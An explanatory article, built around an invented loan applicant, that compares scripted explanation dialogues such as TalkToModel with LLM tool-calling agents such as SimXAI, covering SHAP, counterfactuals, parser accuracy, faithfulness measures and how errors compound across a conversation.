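# Scripted dialogue systems and LLM agents for explaining AI decisions: guarantees, flexibility and reliability

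## What happens between an AI decision and the explanation a user reads?

Explainable AI research aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models, which turn data about a case into a score or a category, to help decide who gets a loan or which patient needs a second look. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to find the reason for a decision by inspecting them. Researchers have therefore written separate programs that compute facts about a model's behaviour. More recently, they have added conversational interfaces to those programs so that people can ask about a decision and get an answer in ordinary language.

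Consider a loan applicant who receives a refusal and types "Why?" into the bank's website. Five steps lie between the decision and what she ends up thinking about it:

1. The conversational layer, the software that handles the exchange with her, interprets the question.
2. It chooses an explanation method, a procedure that computes information about the predictive model's behaviour.
3. The method runs and returns an output, usually numbers or a chart.
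4. The conversational layer words an answer from that output.
5. The applicant reads the answer and forms a belief about the decision.

The predictive model produces its score before the conversation begins, and the conversational layer plays no part in it. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is a different problem. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar division for software, in which one module interprets the question and picks the explanation, a second generates the explanation, a third words the response, and a screen displays it.

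### An invented applicant and her questions

Suppose the applicant wants to borrow 180,000. The bank's predictive model scores each application between 0 and 1 using three features, or input variables: credit history, loan amount and income. The bank approves applications that score 0.50 or above. Hers scores 0.38, so the bank refuses it. The average application scores 0.62. The applicant, her bank and every figure about her, here and later, are invented.

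Her "why" could mean several things. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted the possibilities into a question bank, a list of prototypical questions that users might ask about an AI system. It has nine categories, some of them about the training data or the model as a whole. These five concern a single decision:

| Question type | What the applicant might ask | Methods that can help |
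|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model give me this score? | SHAP, counterfactual, decision path |
| Why not | Why did I not get an approval? | Counterfactual |
| What if | What if I asked for 150,000? | What-if query, partial dependence plot |
| How to be that | What is the least I would have to change to get approved? | Counterfactual, what-if query |
| How to still be this | Which changes would leave the refusal in place? | Decision path, what-if query |

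Liao and colleagues discussed the question bank with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who often ranked understanding a particular decision as the top need. What-if and how-to-be questions ranked low, possibly because few commercial products answered them at the time and people may not ask for what they have never seen. These rankings also came from practitioners speaking on behalf of their users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically. Builders of explanation software still rely on it. For example, in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) matched five explanation methods to its question types for a loan-approval experiment, and those five cover most of what the applicant could want to know.

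### Five explanation methods

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) answers why. It is a form of feature attribution, meaning that it gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for one score. For the applicant it returns −0.21 for credit history, −0.09 for loan amount and +0.06 for income. Added to the average score, these contributions give her own:

0.62 − 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.38

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. Its general form is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the score for case x, φ₀ is the average score and the other terms are the contributions of the M features. To calculate one contribution, SHAP compares the model's expected score when the feature's value is known with its expected score when the value is unknown. The difference can depend on which other features are already known,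 so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could become known. Three features make 8 combinations of known and unknown values, and the eleven features in He and colleagues' loan task make 2,048. Because the computation needed for exact values grows so quickly, Lundberg and Lee offer approximations, some of which assume that the features vary independently of one another. Loan data will often break that assumption, since people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans.

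A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. It answers "how to be that", and often "why not" as well. For the applicant, a search finds that lowering the loan from 180,000 to 140,000, with everything else unchanged, raises the score to 0.53, which is enough for approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people subject to automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a better one.

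The ideal counterfactual for Wachter and colleagues changes as little as possible. But there are usually several candidates, and they note that the smallest change is not always the most helpful. An applicant who cannot repair her credit history this year gains little from learning that a slightly better one would have been enough. Counterfactuals also require no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. The 0.53 is a fact about the model's score and doesn't establish whether she would repay the smaller loan.

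The SHAP contribution of −0.09 for loan amount and the counterfactual gain of 0.15 from a smaller loan can both be right. SHAP averages over many comparisons with typical applications, while the counterfactual search reran the model on one specific edit. A user who read the SHAP contribution as a forecast would wrongly expect the smaller loan to raise the score only to 0.47, which is still a refusal.

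The other three methods are simpler. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average score changes as one feature varies, such as the loan amount from 50,000 to 300,000. It answers what-if questions about applicants in general, and He and colleagues use it for the question bank's broader "how" questions, which concern the model's overall logic. A what-if query lets the user change a value and run the predictive model again, so the applicant could enter 150,000 and see the new score. A decision path lists the tests that lead to an outcome in a decision tree, a model made up of successive questions about the input. It answers "why" questions, and also "how to still be this" questions, because the outcome stays the same as long as the results of those tests do. When the predictive model is not itself a tree, the path has to come from a simpler tree that approximates it, and Liao and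 colleagues caution that the approximation may not cover every case.

### What can go wrong at each step

Interpretation is difficult because users phrase the same request in many ways. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of one person asking for the most important features and another asking what inputs the model relied on, when both want feature importance. Follow-up questions are also difficult because they can depend on earlier turns. If the applicant then types "And with a smaller one?", the software has to infer from the previous turn that she means a smaller loan. If it guesses wrong, it may give an accurate answer to a question she did not ask.

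Even after the software has understood a question, there may be a choice between explanation methods. A SHAP chart answers "why", but it is of little use to someone who wanted to know how to get the loan. Methods of the same kind also differ. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple model around a single case, often runs faster than SHAP, while SHAP has the more robust implementation. Of the 26 practitioners they interviewed, 17 wanted the system to choose which explanation to run. Leaving the choice to the system is convenient, but it makes it hard for users to notice when the method is wrong for their question.

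The way an explanation is computed can make it misleading. Small changes to an input sometimes alter the explanation greatly, and some methods return different results when run twice on the same case. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) therefore treat SHAP values as useful but noisy evidence. They trust counterfactuals and edited inputs more, where the evidence is the model's own output on the changed case.

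Putting a sound result into words can then introduce errors. An answer may drop the minus sign from a contribution or include a reason that no explanation method returned. The risk is greatest when a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce language, composes the answer freely.

Finally, the reader may misinterpret a correct answer or not understand it at all. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, illustrate this with a scenario adapted from studies of older adults. Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app which of the things she told it caused concern. The reply lists her fatigue reports, average blood pressure and medication adherence score. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she does not mention the matter at her next doctor's appointment. The loan applicant could instead take the 0.53 as a promise, although the bank may change its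 model or its threshold before she applies again.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The applicant sees only the final wording, which can read equally well no matter which step failed. Judging the answer requires checking separately whether it matches the explanation method's output, whether it matches the model, and whether it merely sounds right.

*Faithfulness to the output* means that an answer conveys what the explanation method returned and adds nothing unsupported. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, measure this as "response-to-tool faithfulness" and state that it does not cover the method's own accuracy. *Faithfulness to the model* means that an explanation correctly describes how the predictive model behaves. In a practical test from Kim and colleagues, if an explanation attributes a decision to a feature, editing that feature should change the decision. *Plausibility*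 is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is true.

These properties come apart easily, as three possible answers to the applicant show:

- "Credit history lowered your score by 0.21, more than any other factor." This matches the SHAP output. Suppose, though, that an engineer replaces her credit history with a spotless one and the score stays at 0.38. The sentence would then be faithful to the output and unfaithful to the model.
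- "You would have got the loan if you had asked for 140,000." This is true of the model. If the software had run only SHAP, however, nothing in the output would support it, and the sentence would be a lucky guess.
- "Your income was too low." A loan officer might well give this reason, so it is plausible. It contradicts the SHAP output, in which income raised the score by 0.06.

Checking the first property requires only the answer and the method's output, but checking the second requires access to the predictive model, which an applicant almost never has.

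### Why researchers wanted a dialogue

Explanation methods mostly deliver a single chart, list or sentence. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that people explain things to each other differently. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two relevant causes, not a complete list. Miller also describes explaining as social, because it passes knowledge to a particular person and depends on what that person already knows. He adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's distinction between finding the cause of an event and conveying it to someone, where conveying it follows the rules of conversation.

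This matters for the refused applicant because she asks "why" without stating the comparison she has in mind. She may be asking why she was refused when her brother was not, or why this year's application failed when last year's succeeded. The model's data do not contain that comparison, so she has to supply it. One of Liao and colleagues' informants had the same problem with a tool for managing sales inventory. LIME could attribute a poor sales prediction to a garment's boot cut, but the informant wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

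Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation methods in their work, and 24 of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. Twenty-three wanted to be able to ask follow-up questions. Twenty-four also wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations were, which a conversational layer does not provide by itself. The interviews are good evidence that experienced users want dialogue, but they do not establish that it improves anyone's understanding. Doctors who run SHAP regularly may also want different things from a loan applicant who has never heard of it.

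Miller adds that a social explanation need not use natural language, so designers have many options. The simplest is a *menu dialogue*, in which the user picks questions from buttons or lists. The menu that He and colleagues built for their loan task includes a request for the minimum change that would switch the prediction. A *grammar-based dialogue* accepts typed questions, translates them into a fixed set of commands and answers from templates. The best-known example is TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023. Both designs are scripted dialogues, since their designers write the possible steps and answer texts in advance. In an *LLM agent*, a language model chooses which explanation method to call and writes the answer itself. SimXAI is an LLM agent with eleven functions based on a later version of the question bank.

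Lakkaraju and colleagues recognized the trade-off before LLM agents of this kind were common. They suggested scripted responses for settings where unpredictable text is unacceptable, but noted that these take a lot of work to write and may be too rigid for a conversation of several turns. All three designs can use the same explanation methods, so an engineer can replace the conversational layer without changing the SHAP values or the counterfactual search.

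## How does a scripted dialogue explain a decision, and what can it guarantee?

Most scripted dialogues for explaining AI decisions share a design that is much older than explainable AI. Nguyen and colleagues, in their SimXAI paper, trace it to GUS (Genial Understanding System), which Daniel Bobrow and colleagues described in 1977. The design divides the conversational layer into three components:

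1. *Intent recognition* identifies what the user wants. An intent is a kind of request that the designers planned for, such as "explain this score". The details that complete a request, such as a loan amount, go into slots.
2. The *dialogue manager* keeps a record of the conversation and applies rules to determine the next step, which may be to run an explanation method or to ask for a missing detail.
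3. *Response generation* puts the result into a template, a prewritten text with blanks.

When the loan applicant types "What if I asked for 150,000?", intent recognition labels her message as a what-if request and puts 150,000 in the slot for the loan amount. Because no required information is missing, the dialogue manager runs the predictive model on the edited application. A template then turns the new score into a sentence. If she had typed "What if I asked for less?", the slot would be empty and the dialogue manager would ask her for a figure.

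### A menu dialogue for the loan applicant

A menu dialogue hardly needs intent recognition, because each button stands for exactly one request. The designers define a set of states, or points in the conversation, and specify where each button leads. A small menu for the applicant could have four states:

| State | What the applicant sees | Buttons and where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The refusal and her score | "Why?" → Reasons; "What would get me approved?" → Change; "Try another amount" → What-if |
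| Reasons | The SHAP contributions | "What would get me approved?" → Change; "Back" → Start |
| Change | The counterfactual | "Try another amount" → What-if; "Back" → Start |
| What-if | A box for a loan amount, then the new score | "Try again" → What-if; "Back" → Start |

Each state also has a button that ends the conversation, which makes 13 buttons in all. When the applicant presses "Why?", the software runs SHAP and fetches this template:

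> Your application scored {score}, and approval requires {threshold}. The average application scores {average}. Compared with that average, {feature 1} {direction 1} your score by {size 1}, {feature 2} {direction 2} it by {size 2} and {feature 3} {direction 3} it by {size 3}.

A few rules fill the slots. The software sorts the features by the size of their contributions, writes "lowered" for a negative contribution and "raised" for a positive one, and prints the size without its sign. The applicant reads:

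> Your application scored 0.38, and approval requires 0.50. The average application scores 0.62. Compared with that average, credit history lowered your score by 0.21, loan amount lowered it by 0.09 and income raised it by 0.06.

Menu dialogues built for research work similarly. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) describes one for loan decisions that offers the five explanation methods introduced earlier. Each state contains its text, any images and the choices that lead to other states. A component called the action unit updates the state after each choice and requests an explanation from the server if the new state needs one. An extended version asks users which features they consider important and adds comments on those features to later explanations. A script can therefore adapt to its user if the designers have planned how.

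The script also influences what users look at. He et al. used a similar menu in their experiment and suspect that its fixed order of messages biased which explanations people opened.

### How TalkToModel turns a question into an answer

TalkToModel replaces the buttons with a text box. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, designed it for any classifier that works on tabular data. It has about two dozen operations, such as selecting a group of cases, changing a value, making a prediction, ranking features and searching for counterfactuals. A grammar defines which arguments each operation accepts and how operations combine. The question "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes this command:

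`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

For each dataset, the grammar accepts only the feature names and categories found in the data. For numerical features, it accepts only numbers that appear in the user's message, so the software can't make up a loan amount, although it can attach the right number to the wrong feature.

A language model translates, or parses, each question into a command. To train it, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 question patterns with matching command patterns. Software filled the blanks with a dataset's features and values, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. The parser writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, TalkToModel sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the grammar. This technique, called guided decoding, ensures that the software can run the command, but not that the command matches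 the question.

TalkToModel is therefore still a scripted dialogue even though it contains an LLM, because the LLM only translates the question and never writes the answer. Suppose the applicant's file is number 27 and she asks how likely approval would be if she borrowed 140,000. The LLM might translate this into `filter id 27 and change loan amount set 140000 and likelihood`. The software would then select her file, change the loan amount in a copy, and run the predictive model again.

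Questions about feature importance require another step, because several explanation methods could answer them. TalkToModel compares SHAP with four settings of LIME, unless the user asks for a particular method. It adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score moves:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the score for case x, m marks which features to disturb, εₙ is the nth set of random changes, ⊙ applies those changes only to the marked features, and N is 10,000. The software calculates this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of all features. It adds up each method's results and uses the method with the highest total, because disturbing features that matter should move the score more. If two methods are within 0.01 of each other, it uses the one with the more stable ranking.

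Each operation has its own response template. TalkToModel fills the templates for the operations in the command and joins them into one answer, which also restates the cases and changes it covers. When a user asks about patients over 30, for example, the answer repeats "age greater than 30.0" before reporting that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them. It then reports that the figure would be 69.9% if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. This repetition makes the answers stiff, but users can notice from it when the system has misread their question.

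### How well TalkToModel performed in 2022

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to rephrase each question eight times. After discarding poor rephrasings, they counted how often the parser produced exactly the right command. The best version, a fine-tuned model called T5 Large, scored as follows:

| Dataset | Test questions | Command structure seen in training | New command structure | Overall |
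|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (credit risk) | 201 | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 146 | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

Exact matching is a strict test because it counts harmless differences from the expected command as errors. Even so, the parser turned between 23% and 37% of the questions into a different command from the expected one, and guided decoding ensured that the software could run all of these commands. The parser did worst on new combinations of operations, although supporting such combinations is the main reason to use a grammar.

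The user study was more encouraging. It compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a point-and-click tool, on a model that predicts diabetes. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning each answered five questions with one system and five with the other. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard. Of those answers, 91.8% were correct with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The machine learning group got every answer right with TalkToModel and 62.5% right with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

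These results mainly concern how quickly people can look things up. Typical questions asked for the three most important features for a group of patients, or for one patient's predicted risk after a change in BMI. Two questions about feature importance caused nearly half of the dashboard errors, because answering them took several steps in the dashboard but only one sentence in TalkToModel. Aishwarya also points out that the comparison did not test for statistical significance.

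In the study, TalkToModel failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages, far fewer than the parsing test would suggest. This may be partly because participants had followed a tutorial and were working through set questions. Users did much worse with it in a later trial by Nguyen and colleagues, where some questions depended on earlier ones.

### Other scripted designs

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that process text, including one that detects offensive tweets. Its best parser identifies the intent and the slots separately. The parser was exactly right on 79% to 84% of the questions typed by participants in the user study, but this result cannot be compared directly with TalkToModel's because the data and operations differ. If several intents receive high scores, InterroLang asks which one the user meant, and if a request for a counterfactual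 does not identify a case, it asks for one.

The first XAgent matches each user message to a reference question, which has an explanation method assigned to it. To build the system, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, started from Liao and colleagues' question bank and added paraphrases. According to *XAgent*, their paper on the 2024 version, a language model generated the paraphrases and human annotators scored them to produce a phrase bank. A classifier trained on the phrase bank does the matching. If the match was too uncertain, the first XAgent declined to answer and the conversation stopped. The later version offers the five most similar questions instead.

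Matching a question to a list is simpler than parsing it, but it only works for questions on the list. TalkToModel parses questions, so it can combine a group of patients, a change in BMI and a request for the top three features even if nobody has listed that combination.

In 2022, Wijekoon and colleagues proposed another structure, the behaviour tree, which arranges small tasks in a hierarchy. The software works through the branches in order and moves to an alternative when a task fails. For the applicant, one branch could check whether she has named a feature, ask her for one if she hasn't, and then run SHAP. Designers can reuse this branch for several types of question, whereas in a simple state diagram they would have to draw the steps separately for each.

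### What a script can guarantee

Designers can review every possible answer in the applicant's menu before anyone uses it, because the number of answers is finite. A score rounded to two decimal places, for instance, has 101 possible values. In practice, reviewers read each template once and try it with extreme values. This works only if every slot is limited to numbers and items from a fixed list. InterroLang breaks this rule by including free-text rationales written by a language model. It generates them in advance, so someone could still check them, but only one at a time. TalkToModel's operations can be combined in too many ways for anyone to read every complete answer, so reviewers have to check the templates and how they join.

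A script can also give the same answer each time if the application, the predictive model, the bank's threshold and any earlier turns that affect the answer stay the same. The explanation method must be repeatable too. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so the applicant might see −0.21 for credit history today and −0.20 tomorrow. An engineer can prevent this by fixing the random seed or storing the first result. InterroLang, however, deliberately picks some of its fallback replies at random to sound less mechanical.

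Every number in a templated answer can come from a computation if the designers connect each slot to the right output. If a designer types "0.50" into the template instead of using a slot, and the bank later raises its threshold to 0.55, the software would give every applicant the wrong threshold. The counterfactual score of 0.53 would then look like an approval. If the designer forgets the rule for negative contributions, the software would wrongly report that credit history raised the applicant's score. But these faults recur every time the software uses the template, so a well-chosen test can expose them and a single edit can fix each one.

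Testers can try every path through a menu because they know every possible input. They can press all 13 buttons in a few minutes, although the loan-amount box needs separate checks for entries such as zero or a word. If a system accepts typed questions, its designers can test every operation, but they can only sample the ways people might phrase a request, as Slack and colleagues did with their crowd workers.

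### A correct answer to the wrong question

With a menu, the software can't misinterpret a question, because pressing a button selects the command directly. The user can still press the wrong button, for instance "Why?" when she wants to know how to get approved. If she types her question instead, the software can match it to the wrong command.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a TalkToModel user who asked what would happen if a patient's glucose level were 50. The system answered that the model would still predict no diabetes. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. With glucose at 105, the model predicted no diabetes. The template correctly reported the output of the command that TalkToModel ran, but the user had not intended that command.

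The only clue was that the answer mentioned BMI. A nurse would probably notice, since a BMI of 105 is extraordinarily high. The loan applicant might miss a similar mistake if she followed a question about loan amount with "What if it was 120,000?", because the figure could just as easily be an income.

TalkToModel handles context with two operations that retrieve the last filter and the last operation. These work well when the user says "them" to mean the group of people in the previous question. InterroLang stores the number of the last case mentioned, which lets the system interpret "it" when the user means that case. Pronouns that refer to a feature are harder for both systems to interpret.

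The question "What about the other one?" requires even more of the software. Suppose the applicant reads that credit history and loan amount lowered her score, asks about credit history and then types this question. She probably means loan amount. To infer that, the software has to track which factors it listed and which one she has already asked about, and exclude income because it raised her score. A designer could write a rule for this case, but "the first one" and "the one that helped" would each need a separate rule.

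Some failures are frustrating, but the user can at least tell that she hasn't received an answer. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, InterroLang had just given the prediction for case 81 when the user asked how to change "the instance" to get a different result. It replied that this was probably outside its expertise. When a user asked XAgent only "Why?", it said it was unsure of the question and offered alternatives. These examples come from researchers presenting a replacement for these systems, so they show how scripts can fail but not how often.

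### What no script can guarantee

A template will report an explanation faithfully even when the explanation is bad. The ten students who tried InterroLang rated its counterfactual answers positively for correctness only 40% of the time. Feldhus and colleagues attributed much of this to the method that generated the counterfactuals. It often found no edit that changed the prediction, and rewriting the template would not have solved that problem.

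A correct answer also doesn't guarantee understanding. In a second InterroLang study, six participants read explanations and guessed what the model had predicted. They guessed correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, but sometimes the explanation gave them false confidence and led them to the wrong guess. Four of the six had co-written the paper, so the applicant could easily do worse. Slack and colleagues warn that TalkToModel's ease of use could give inexperienced people a false sense of trust.

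The user's question may also fall outside the script. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) argues that template-based systems can handle only a limited set of predefined queries. Slack and colleagues found a command for 30 of the 31 core questions in the question bank, after setting aside questions about the social context of a model. This coverage is broad, but some of the matches are loose. For example, for "Why are instance A and B given different predictions?", TalkToModel compares the feature importances of the two cases. The applicant could use this to ask why her brother got a loan, but only if his application were in the data and the bank were willing to reveal it.

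### What wider coverage costs

Extending a script takes work, and some of that work grows much faster than the script itself. Suppose the bank wants to let applicants ask each of the five question types in the earlier table about each feature, in any order and with repeats allowed. The number of possible conversations is:

| | 3 features | 11 features |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 15 | 55 |
| One follow-up | 225 | 3,025 |
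| Two follow-ups | 3,375 | 166,375 |

Adding a sixth question type would raise the last figure to 287,496. The designers don't need a template for each conversation, because five templates with a slot for the feature's name could in principle cover all 55 single questions. But "if your {feature} had been lower" makes sense for a loan amount and not for marital status or property area, which are both in Aishwarya's data, so the designers would need extra wording for features like these.

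The amount of testing needed depends on how much of the earlier conversation the software uses. If each answer depends only on the current question, testers can check the 55 answers separately, along with the 3,025 moves from one question to the next. If "it" in a question can refer to something two turns back, the same question can require different answers in different conversations, so testers also have to consider the larger numbers of longer question sequences.

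If users type their questions, the software must also be trained to recognize them. When Slack and colleagues retrained a smaller parser on random subsets of their 687 question patterns, accuracy fell. For familiar types of command, accuracy was still rising when they used the full set, which suggests that more patterns would have helped. For a new dataset, TalkToModel generates training pairs automatically but needs a parser trained on them, while XAgent needs a new file of templates describing the features and the response to each question.

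## How does an LLM agent choose and word an explanation, and what can it guarantee?

An LLM agent uses one language model and a list of functions for intent recognition, dialogue management and response generation. It has two parts, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the LLM and the *harness*. The LLM only produces text. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the LLM's input, runs the functions and stores the conversation. When an answer requires SHAP values, the agent gets them through what engineers call *tool calling*. The LLM writes the name of a function and its arguments (the values to pass to it), and the harness runs the function and adds the result to the LLM's next input.

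Nguyen and colleagues built SimXAI on ToolACE-2.5, an existing 8-billion-parameter LLM for tool calling, without training it further. They wrote a specification for each of SimXAI's eleven functions, giving its name, arguments and output and describing when to call it. The specification for counterfactuals includes a sample question, "How can I change this instance to get prediction X?" To add a twelfth function, the bank's engineers would write one more specification and connect it to the explanation software, without needing new templates or a retrained parser.

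Each function answers a type of question, so the LLM can choose a counterfactual over a feature attribution. It cannot choose SHAP over LIME, because the bank's engineers decide which method each function runs. Nguyen and colleagues state that SimXAI neither selects nor validates explanation methods.

### The tool-calling loop

SimXAI handles each message in six steps:

1. The LLM decides whether the question needs a function at all. If it doesn't, the LLM answers from its own knowledge and the loop ends.
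2. The LLM selects a function.
3. It extracts the arguments from the message and the earlier conversation.
4. If a required argument is missing, it searches the conversation again, and asks the user if the search finds nothing. This step repeats until the arguments are complete.
5. The harness runs the function.
6. The LLM writes an answer from the question, the conversation and the function's output.

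Suppose the loan applicant types "Why was I refused?" The LLM selects `get_local_explanation`, which needs a case and its predicted label. Her file number and the refusal, already in the conversation, supply both. The harness runs SHAP, and the LLM might write that her credit history counted against her most, followed by the size of the loan, and that her income helped.

She then types, "I can't fix the first one by spring. How far would the other have to come down?" To interpret this, the software must identify credit history as the first factor listed in the previous answer, loan amount as the other factor that hurt her, and "have to" as meaning "to get approved". TalkToModel's two context operations do not record the order in which an answer listed the features. An LLM has the whole conversation in its input, so it can often infer all three. It selects `explain_how_to_be_that` with approval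 as the target, and the search returns the loan of 140,000 and the score of 0.53. The LLM then answers that a request for 140,000 would have been enough.

The applicant is slightly lucky to get a suggestion that changes only the loan amount. SimXAI's counterfactual function takes a case, a target label and the number of suggestions to generate. It has no argument for "change only the loan amount", so even if the LLM understood her request, the search could equally have returned a better credit history, which she has just ruled out. In that case, the LLM could request several suggestions and look for one that changes only the loan amount, or the engineers could add the missing argument.

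### Answers without an explanation method

If the LLM decides in the first step of the loop that a question needs no function, no explanation method runs. This is reasonable when the applicant asks what "credit history" means, or which factor in the last answer was the largest.

The risk is greater when she asks, "Is it because I'm self-employed?" The bank's predictive model has three features, and employment status is not one of them. The LLM could establish this by calling a function that describes the model or its data. If it skips the call, it might instead write that lenders often regard irregular income as a risk. That may be true of lenders and sounds like an explanation, but it is wrong about her refusal. The measure of faithfulness to the output doesn't apply here, because without a function call there is no output to compare the answer with.

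The harness can detect when the LLM answers without running a function, and it can label or block those answers. Blocking all of them would also block definitions and replies to "thank you". To block only unsupported answers about the decision, the software would first have to recognize which questions are about the decision, which it could get wrong. Even if a function call is required, the LLM can run SHAP and still add a reason of its own in the last step.

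### What the harness can enforce

The harness runs only the functions on its list. If the LLM requests a function that does not exist, or one that would change the applicant's file, the harness can reject the request. It can also check arguments before it runs a function. For example, the bank could require that a loan amount be between 50,000 and 300,000 and appear in the user's messages. The safest design takes the file number from the applicant's login, never from the LLM, so that the agent cannot explain somebody else's refusal to her.

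These checks stop invalid requests, but a valid request can still be wrong. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it does not check how many bags the customer must pay for, so the agent must work that out from the airline's policy. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed shop conversations with GPT-4o, then a leading model, and traced 55% of the failures to wrong function arguments or wrong information given to the customer. The agent had usually chosen the right kind of function but filled in a wrong value.

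The harness can also log every request, argument and output. A log does not prevent a bad answer, but an auditor can later compare what the applicant read with what SHAP returned. For an LLM agent, the limits of enforcement are therefore as follows:

| The harness can ensure that | It cannot ensure that |
|---|---|
| only permitted functions run | the LLM selects the function that answers the question |
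| each argument has an allowed type and value | the value belongs to the feature the user meant |
| the log contains every output unchanged | the answer repeats the output correctly and adds nothing |
| the same request to a repeatable method returns the same numbers | the LLM makes the same request, or writes the same answer, next time |

A scripted dialogue also offers everything in the left column, and correctly built templates ensure that the answer repeats the output. An LLM agent repeats the output only with some probability, which someone has to measure.

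### How often SimXAI got each step right

Nguyen and colleagues tested three parts of the process. They tested function choice on existing collections of single questions, short conversations that they assembled from one of those collections, and longer conversations that another LLM, GPT-5.1, wrote about a sentiment classifier and a heart-rate model. To test faithfulness to the output, they wrote the correct function output for each question by hand and judged whether SimXAI's answer preserved it. They measured contextual coherence as the share of follow-up questions for which the answer made proper use of the earlier conversation.

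| Test | Questions | Function choice | Faithfulness to the output | Contextual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% | – | – |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% | – | – |
| Sentiment conversations | 40 | 92.5% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Heart-rate conversations | 31 | 96% | 91.5% | 94.7% |

These are good results for a small model with no training on the task. In the user study, people also answered more questions correctly with SimXAI than with TalkToModel's original conversational layer. But the percentages are based on too little evidence to justify their decimal places.

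The best scores for function choice come from the conversations that GPT-5.1 wrote, which contain few questions and no real users. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these scores are higher because the earlier conversation helps the LLM work out what the user wants. Another possible reason is that GPT-5.1's instructions for some conversations included SimXAI's eleven function specifications, so the questions were likely to match the functions closely. Five members of the research group rated the conversations' realism at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The 86% score from the 462 single questions is based on the most data.

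The LLM can also choose the right function but give it the wrong arguments before an explanation method runs. The score counts a request as correct if the LLM selected the right function, whatever arguments it supplied. If the applicant asked about a loan of 120,000 and the LLM entered 120,000 as her income, the request would still count as correct.

It is unclear how many items the faithfulness tests used. The paper reports 71 question–answer pairs across the two sets, which matches the 40 and 31 questions in the conversations. But a score of 93.6% is impossible with 40 items, as is 91.5% with 31. Both scores fit sets of 47, with 44 and 43 correct answers. So does a third figure for the heart-rate set, where an LLM judge agreed with the human annotator 76.6% of the time (36 of 47) on whether a question depended on earlier turns. The appendix does not explain why the scores don't match the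 reported set sizes.

The samples are small. With 43 correct answers out of 47, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 97%. The coherence scores of 90.9% and 94.7% may rest on even fewer items, since they match 10 out of 11 and 18 out of 19. The faithfulness questions also include simple lookups, such as what the model predicted, and an answer that reports one label can go wrong in fewer ways than one that reports the sizes and signs of eleven SHAP contributions.

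### How errors add up over a conversation

A user gets a good answer only if the LLM both selects the right function and reports its output faithfully. Using the heart-rate results, and assuming that the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of this is:

0.96 × 0.915 ≈ 0.88

For a conversation with five answers, the chance that all five are good is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 52%. The sentiment results give 49%. If the applicant's questions are more like the 462 single questions, where the LLM selected the right function 86% of the time, the chance falls to about 30%.

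Real errors are probably not independent, because a confusing case or an unusual way of writing may cause several in one conversation and none in the next. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in the same conversations, 88% of conversations would be free of them. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although a slightly misleading adjective matters less than a reversed sign. On the other hand, it leaves out wrong arguments and assumes that every explanation method's output was correct.

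Errors also compound in a scripted dialogue, since it can misread each new question. But if its templates are right, the second factor is 1, so a script that chose the right function 96% of the time would complete 82% of five-answer conversations without error. A script is unlikely to reach 96% on typed questions, given TalkToModel's parsing scores, so neither design is better at both steps.

### Why an average does not measure consistency

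Suppose a bank tests its agent on 100 questions, asks each one eight times, and finds that 92% of the answers are correct. The agent might answer 92 of the questions correctly every time and fail on the other eight every time, or it might have a 92% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked.

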